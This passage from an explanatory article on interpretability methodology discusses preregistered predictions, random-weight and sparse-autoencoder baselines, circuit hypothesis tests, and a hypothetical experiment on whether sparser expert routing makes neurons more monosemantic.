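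Rotated hidden states are expected in a space with no privileged basis, so a claim about a single coordinate of the hidden state is unlikely to hold in the next training run. But the reconstruction scores don't show that the networks share features, because the autoencoder in the bracket network explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A stricter check compared when each autoencoder direction was active on the same text in two Pythia networks. The average correlation rose from less than 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so much of the difference remained. None of the four thresholds covered the rotation hypothesis, which was proposed because the results missed them, so it needs its own test with predictions logged in advance.

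### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a standard procedure for such tests, with three stages:

1. *Predict.* Derive a test from the claimed mechanism, preregister it before generating the test data, and apply it blind to networks that played no part in developing it.
2. *Intervene.* Change the mechanism directly, for instance by editing weights, and check that larger changes have larger effects and that control changes don't have the same effect.
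3. *Validate.* Freeze all settings and check whether the claim still holds under conditions unlike the original ones.

Bugaud logged predictions about small recurrent networks in advance, based on the claim that some dimensions of their internal state don't respond to the input. On 300 new networks, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 97% of the time. At the threshold fixed in advance, 97.8% of the cases it labeled positive were positive, and it identified 92% of all positive cases. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, which is good evidence that the thresholds were demanding.

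The procedure suits predictions about architecture because these are also claims about a whole population of networks. The claim that expert layers reduce superposition, for example, should hold for the next network somebody trains as well as the one already examined. However, training 300 language models with expert layers takes far more compute than training 300 small recurrent networks.

### What a log leaves open

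Logging a prediction prevents a researcher from changing it after seeing the result, but the researcher still chooses what to test. The forum author picked mazes because it was clear what the next step requires. This was less clear for the web logs. A user who has already downloaded several large files may behave differently, so the running count might help to predict the next request. If so, representing the count would be useful to the network, and the result is stronger evidence against the author's judgment of what is useful than against the hypothesis. To settle this, one could also choose a measure of usefulness before the experiment, such as how much a simple predictor improves when it is given the count.

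A researcher can fill a log with easy predictions, so 83 successes out of 130 mean little unless readers know how likely each one seemed beforehand. Recording a probability with each prediction would help. If Mishchenko and Gavrilin had given every prediction a 90% chance, they should have expected about 117 successes, and 83 would have shown serious overconfidence. If they had given each a 60% chance, they should have expected 78, and their estimates would look about right.

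Researchers also change their plans as they learn, and a log is useful only if it shows those changes. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of language models as auditors of medical prediction networks, acknowledges that its later conditions were designed after earlier results were known. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which examines the language model Mamba-2, preregistered a grid of interventions and the main predictions, added two further experiments as time-stamped amendments before running them, and labeled the controls added during revision as post hoc.

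Revising a hypothesis after a failed prediction is legitimate, but each revision can make it harder to refute. The carry-through hypothesis now covers only early inputs, and it has passed one test. Comparing architectures would be a more demanding test. If attention preserves unneeded inputs, a recurrent network without attention should retain less information about a maze's starting cell than a transformer that predicts the path equally well. The author could record the predicted size of that difference before training either network.

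## What an experiment must control to compare two architectures

A comparison of two architectures is informative only if the result could have contradicted the prediction and nothing except the architecture explains the difference. Preregistering a prediction keeps researchers from changing it later, but it doesn't help if the result was certain to match. For example, a length penalty raises the modularity score Q whether or not the groups of neurons do separate jobs, so anyone could safely predict that Q will rise.

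### From a vague claim to one that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field relied too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They showed how to do better by rewriting one claim four times:

1. *Very weak.* Neurons selective for a feature are the foundation of what networks do. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here.
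2. *Weak.* If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. This could be false, but some such neurons would exist by chance, and finding them doesn't show that the network needs them.
3. *Average.* If the best accuracy depends on selective neurons, disabling them should lower it.
4. *Strong.* Disabling neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that mixes several of them should do more damage.

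The strong version of a prediction includes a rival explanation and the result that would favor it. "Expert layers make neurons more monosemantic" is closer to the weak version, because it doesn't specify the size of the increase, the baseline, or which result would point to another cause.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, repeated the demand and added that claims should be reproducible and predictive. In their example, a translation model chooses a masculine word for "doctor", and one neuron seems responsible. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could represent either property, and finding out which requires new data with female doctors or men who aren't doctors. Lee and colleagues think mechanistic research does better than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticized but often still falls short. For instance,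 changing one feature may affect several behaviors or have different effects on similar inputs.

### Capability and size

A more capable model may have neurons that are easier or harder to describe, whatever its architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that scores for automatic descriptions rose with the size of the model, even when its weights were random. Researchers therefore try to match the two models, but they can't match everything at once:

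| Held equal | What still differs | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | The expert model has more neurons and usually a lower loss | MoE-X had four times as many neurons as its dense baseline |
| Total parameters | The dense model uses more computation per token | The dense toy network used 20 dimensions at a time and the expert networks four or five |
| Loss | Size, computation or both | Weight-sparse transformers needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones |
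| Training computation | Loss, and often the number of neurons | At equal computation, a weight-sparse transformer would be far less capable than a dense one |

These choices can change the result. On the description test, the TopK model trained on children's stories beat an ordinary model with the same loss by 0.26, but beat one with the same number of neurons by 0.20.

Which quantity to hold equal between two architectures depends on the claim being tested. The 2022 argument about superposition concerned networks with equal computation, so comparing networks with equal total parameters doesn't test it. A developer who wants an interpretable model without losing ability would compare models with equal loss. Even those models may differ in what they do well, as when SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. Reporting comparisons that hold different quantities equal lets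 readers see whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Data, recipe and random seeds

Two models from different developers differ in their training text, tokenizer, learning rate and much else. Mixtral and Pythia-12B, for example, also have different kinds of neuron. Training both designs with the same recipe removes most of these differences, but that recipe can suit one design better. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. In a fair experiment, researchers give each design the same number of tuning attempts and choose the settings by loss, so that they don't select settings that happen to give interpretable neurons.

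An experiment must train each architecture from several random seeds, because the claim is about the architecture and each trained network is only one example of it. Scoring many neurons from one network doesn't replace this. Suppose researchers score 512 neurons in each of two models, and the scores of individual neurons have a standard deviation of 0.18. If they treat the neurons as independent, a gap of 0.022 between the averages looks significant at the 5% level. But if retraining the same architecture from a new seed shifts the average with a standard deviation of 0.03, two networks with the same architecture would differ by more than 0.022 about 60% of the time. All 35 models in the TopK study shared one seed, so we can't tell how much this variation affects its results.

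### Structure that appears without learning

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system that has no relevant mechanism. The name comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper's own example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still partly predict whether each was positive or negative.

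Correcting for multiple comparisons helps rule out effects that arose by chance. It doesn't rule out effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. Detecting those requires an untrained network as the baseline, as in the forum study of what transformers keep in their hidden states.

Heap and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

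- the ordinary trained model,
- the same model with every weight replaced by a random one, drawn to keep each matrix's mean and variance,
- the same, except that it kept the trained token embeddings,
- the model as it was before its first training step,
- a negative control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

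Heap and colleagues trained each autoencoder on activations from 100 million tokens. It had 64 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and 32 were active at once. They drew 100 directions from each autoencoder, and a language model described each direction from passages where it was active. The language model was then given passages with some tokens highlighted and judged which highlights fitted the description. The three random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Training some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens didn't change the pattern.

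But the directions in the random networks were much simpler. They tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. One direction in an untrained network responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. It is easy to describe as a detector of that word, but it doesn't separate the word's meanings. Only the trained model had directions that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

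A comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarized other interpretability researchers' replies as saying that Heap and colleagues' result is valid, but is partly explained by how the descriptions were scored. Single-token features are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score. Bricken and colleagues had also tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token features there too, but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues say their result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders capture what a trained model has learned, not that autoencoders fail to capture it.

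Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the weights that determine when each direction is active. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders:

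| Measure | Baselines | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and sparing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline with limited movement can still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any learned direction at right angles to that start. This is far more than the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma's hidden state, which has 2,304 dimensions. The baseline's high scores on reconstruction and descriptions are therefore weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than high scores from a fully frozen baseline would be.

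When comparing architectures, the equivalent control is to score untrained copies of both designs. Suppose design A scores 0.80 before training and 0.85 after, while design B scores 0.55 before and 0.75 after. A's lead was already 0.25 before training, and training reduced it to 0.10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder baselines, such as reinitializing one block or using a partly trained checkpoint. The forum author also trained on shuffled data, a separate control that measures how much the structure depends on word order.

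### Unequal numbers of candidates

When an experiment compares the best unit from each architecture, the architecture with more units to search has an advantage. OLMoE has this advantage in the comparison of its 1,024 experts with OLMo-7B's 32 layers.

Comparing the same number of units from each layer doesn't control for differences in width. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 50 most active units for each concept and measured how many the concepts shared. On news articles about four topics, the share was around 30% in Gemma-2-2B and around 10% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 units. But 50 units are the top 2% of Gemma's 2,304 and the top 0.3% of the autoencoder's, so the comparison takes a much more extreme group from the wider layer. The baseline was also weak, because the Gemma units were coordinates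 of the hidden state, which has no privileged basis.

To make the search fair, researchers can give both designs equally many candidates and score the winners on new texts.

### Scores that the design guarantees

Some measures improve because of how the constraint works, whatever the network learns. Removing weights reduces the number of edges in a circuit, and shortening connections raises Q.

Fereidouni and colleagues' main measure has a similar but less obvious problem. Their separability score compares the distributions of a unit's activations on different concepts. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. On the news articles, the average was 0.339 for Gemma and 0.649 for the smaller autoencoder. But a unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept. A very sparse unit that fires on only one article in the sample gets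 a perfect score, even if it fired at random. If it fires on two random articles from four equally common topics, it has a 25% chance of a perfect score.

Experimenters can measure the effect of sparsity on the score by shuffling the topic labels and recomputing the score, since any separation that remains comes from sparsity alone. Sparsity probably doesn't explain everything, because greater sparsity sometimes lowered the score. On one set of film reviews, the score fell by 18% when the number of active units dropped from 116 to 55.

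A better safeguard is a measure that the constraint doesn't affect. If the design limits connections, researchers can disable groups of neurons and see which abilities get worse. If it limits activations, they can test predictions about how the whole network behaves on new inputs.

### Features that move elsewhere

A constraint on one part of a network can move features into a part that nobody measures. In SoLU models, for example, LayerNorm let the next layer use features encoded in activations too weak for human raters to notice.

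Networks can often do without selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos penalized neurons for responding differently to different classes of image. The networks became less selective with little loss of accuracy, and sometimes accuracy improved. They could still tell the classes apart, so the information they needed had presumably moved to combinations of neurons, where a researcher who scored only single neurons would have missed it.

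An experiment should check how much the network depends on whatever the main measure leaves out. If the main measure ignores weak activations, for example, researchers can set them to zero and record how much the loss rises. Researchers should also count neurons that never fire. If one design has many more of them, a score based on active neurons covers a smaller part of that network.

### Nulls, known cases and blinded raters

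Researchers also need to check a measurement on cases where the answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues created such a case by mixing 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but found only three features. Researchers who looked only at how well it reconstructed the data would have concluded that it worked reasonably well.

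For circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual informal standards into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on an example should reveal nothing about the full model's score.
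- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the result more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to two circuits that programmers had built into a model, which serve as positive controls, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
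| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the person who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A faulty circuit can pass a test that has too little data to detect the fault, so an architecture could seem to have better circuits because experimenters tested them on fewer examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

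Two more lenient tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. All four circuits from trained models did more damage when removed than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. This was no longer true of the Python circuit when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. The result depends on the choice of null, as it did for the families of experts in Command A+, where the one-third selectivity rule ignored the damage caused by removing random experts.

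These tests also matter when comparing circuit sizes. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the circuit for choosing a later year without making it less faithful to the model. If one architecture's circuits contain more of these unnecessary edges, a difference in size may reflect how thoroughly the researchers pruned the circuits. A nonsense task is a useful negative control, because pruning found a circuit even for a rule that the model had no reason to learn.

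People judging the results shouldn't know which design each neuron came from, as in the SoLU study. If the judge is automatic, its instructions must not identify the model. Leavitt and Morcos add that researchers should test whether an explanation helps anyone. They cite a study in which highlighting the important parts of an image did not help people predict a network's answers, and another in which the benefit was small.

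### Why one measure isn't enough

Researchers use "monosemantic" for several properties that a neuron can have separately. The position paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, identifies five criteria in current use. The table pairs each one with a neuron that could meet it and fail another:

| Criterion | A neuron that meets it but fails another |
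|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | It fires only on Spanish text, but serves both grammar and spelling |
| It reliably detects a concept | It fires on every LaTeX subscript, and on something unrelated elsewhere |
| A short description fits it | It fires on the word "trainers" in all its meanings |
| It has one causal role in the computation | It always raises the score of a closing bracket, but nobody can describe briefly when it fires |
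| It can't be split into smaller components | It fires on an unfamiliar mixture of texts that no one can name |

The paper defines monosemanticity by only two conditions. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters to the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe another desirable property, such as being easy to understand. If that is right, raters, probes and automatic descriptions provide only indirect evidence of whether a neuron is monosemantic. Readers who disagree with this definition can still accept that researchers should state the criterion behind a claim.

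The criteria may often agree. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between a unit's stability and its monosemanticity, across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. The correlation is strong, but the two measures could still rank individual units, or two similar architectures, differently.

The choice of threshold is another source of disagreement. Jermyn and colleagues used a 99.9% threshold, which a neuron fails if it responds to one feature at strength 1 and to another at 0.002. They describe the threshold as arbitrary. That is fine for studying trends, but a different threshold could reverse the ranking of two architectures.

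Researchers who use several measures should name one primary measure in advance and say what they will conclude if the others disagree with it.

### A worked example: does sparser routing make neurons more monosemantic?

The following design is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has run. It tests the claim that activating a smaller share of experts makes the typical expert neuron more monosemantic. Researchers train three kinds of language model, each with eight layers, a hidden state of 512 numbers and experts of 256 gated neurons:

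| Design | Active experts per layer | Active share | Active expert parameters | Total expert parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 of 64 | 25% | 50 million | 201 million |
| Fewer active | 4 of 64 | 6.25% | 13 million | 201 million |
| More experts | 16 of 256 | 6.25% | 50 million | 805 million |

The two shares are close to those of Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The "fewer active" model has the same total parameters as the baseline and should be less capable, while the "more experts" model has the same active parameters and should be more capable. If both have more monosemantic neurons than the baseline, neither higher nor lower capability can explain both gains. The same is true of the number of possible combinations of experts, which falls in one comparison and rises in the other.

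All models train on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, with the same penalty for using experts unevenly. The researchers try five learning rates for each design and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.

The primary measure is how well a description of a neuron predicts when it fires. From each model, the researchers randomly draw 512 neurons, 64 per layer, from those that fire often enough to test. A language model describes each neuron from passages that cover its full range of activation strengths. A separate run of the language model then uses only the description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron fires. It fires in ten of them, and in the other ten the router selects its expert but the neuron stays silent. The score is the share of passages sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.50. Because the silent passages come from the same expert, a description such as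 "computer code" doesn't help if the whole expert handles code. This makes the test slightly harder for sparser models, whose experts may receive more similar tokens. The researchers also report the score with silent passages from any text, which is biased in favor of sparser models.

The researchers set the smallest effect that counts at 0.05, or one more passage in 20 sorted correctly. Extra width alone added 0.06 in the TopK study, so a gain below 0.05 would hardly justify choosing an architecture.

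**Number of seeds.** Suppose a model's average score varies between training runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.03. To detect a true difference δ 95% of the time, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each design needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.645)² × σ² / δ²

runs. For a difference of 0.05, this gives 2 × 13.0 × 0.0009 / 0.0025, or about 9.4. Allowing for the small number of runs raises it to 11 per design, or 33 models. The chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 in both comparisons is then at least 90%. The value of σ is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it: the same formula gives about 4 runs if σ is 0.02 and 26 if it is 0.05. The researchers would first estimate it from several extra runs of the baseline, which they would leave out of the final analysis. Scoring more neurons would help very little, because most of the variation is between training runs.

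**Controls.** The researchers run these checks alongside the main test:

- They create artificial polysemantic neurons by adding the activations of two real ones. The test must score these at least 0.05 lower than real neurons, or it isn't sensitive enough.
- Descriptions borrowed from other neurons should score about 0.50.
- Untrained copies of each sparser design must score no more than 0.025 above untrained copies of the baseline.
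- The share of neurons that fire too rarely to test must not differ by more than ten percentage points between designs.

The researchers also compare checkpoints with equal loss, measure how much each design depends on weak activations, and disable individual neurons to see whether the model gets worse where each neuron's description implies it should. These results can't reverse the verdict, but if the baseline does better on the test that disables neurons, the researchers may claim only that neurons in the sparser models are easier to describe.

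**Verdicts.** For each of the two comparisons, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the sparser design's score minus the baseline's. They apply these rules:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A control fails | Undecided |
| At least one interval lies entirely below 0.05 | Refuted as a general claim |
| Both intervals lie entirely above 0, and neither entirely below 0.05 | Confirmed for models of this size |
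| Anything else | Undecided |

With 11 runs per design, each interval should extend about 0.027 on either side of the measured gap. A measured gap of 0.01 in either comparison would refute the claim, because the interval would end at 0.037, below 0.05. Gaps of 0.06 in both comparisons would confirm it. Gaps of 0.03 in both would also confirm it, since a true effect of 0.05 can produce a measured gap that small, but they would leave the size of the benefit uncertain.

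If the score rises only in the design with more experts, the likely cause is the extra neurons rather than sparser routing. If it rises only in the design with fewer active experts, the cause could be the model's lower ability. Either result would refute the general claim and suggest a narrower one to test on new models.

The researchers would file the plan in two stages, following the template by Hofman and colleagues. Before training the 33 models, they would record the designs, the measure, the controls and the rules for reaching a verdict. After training, but before scoring any neurons, they would add the final settings and list every run that failed, so that nobody could later drop a run because its neurons scored badly.
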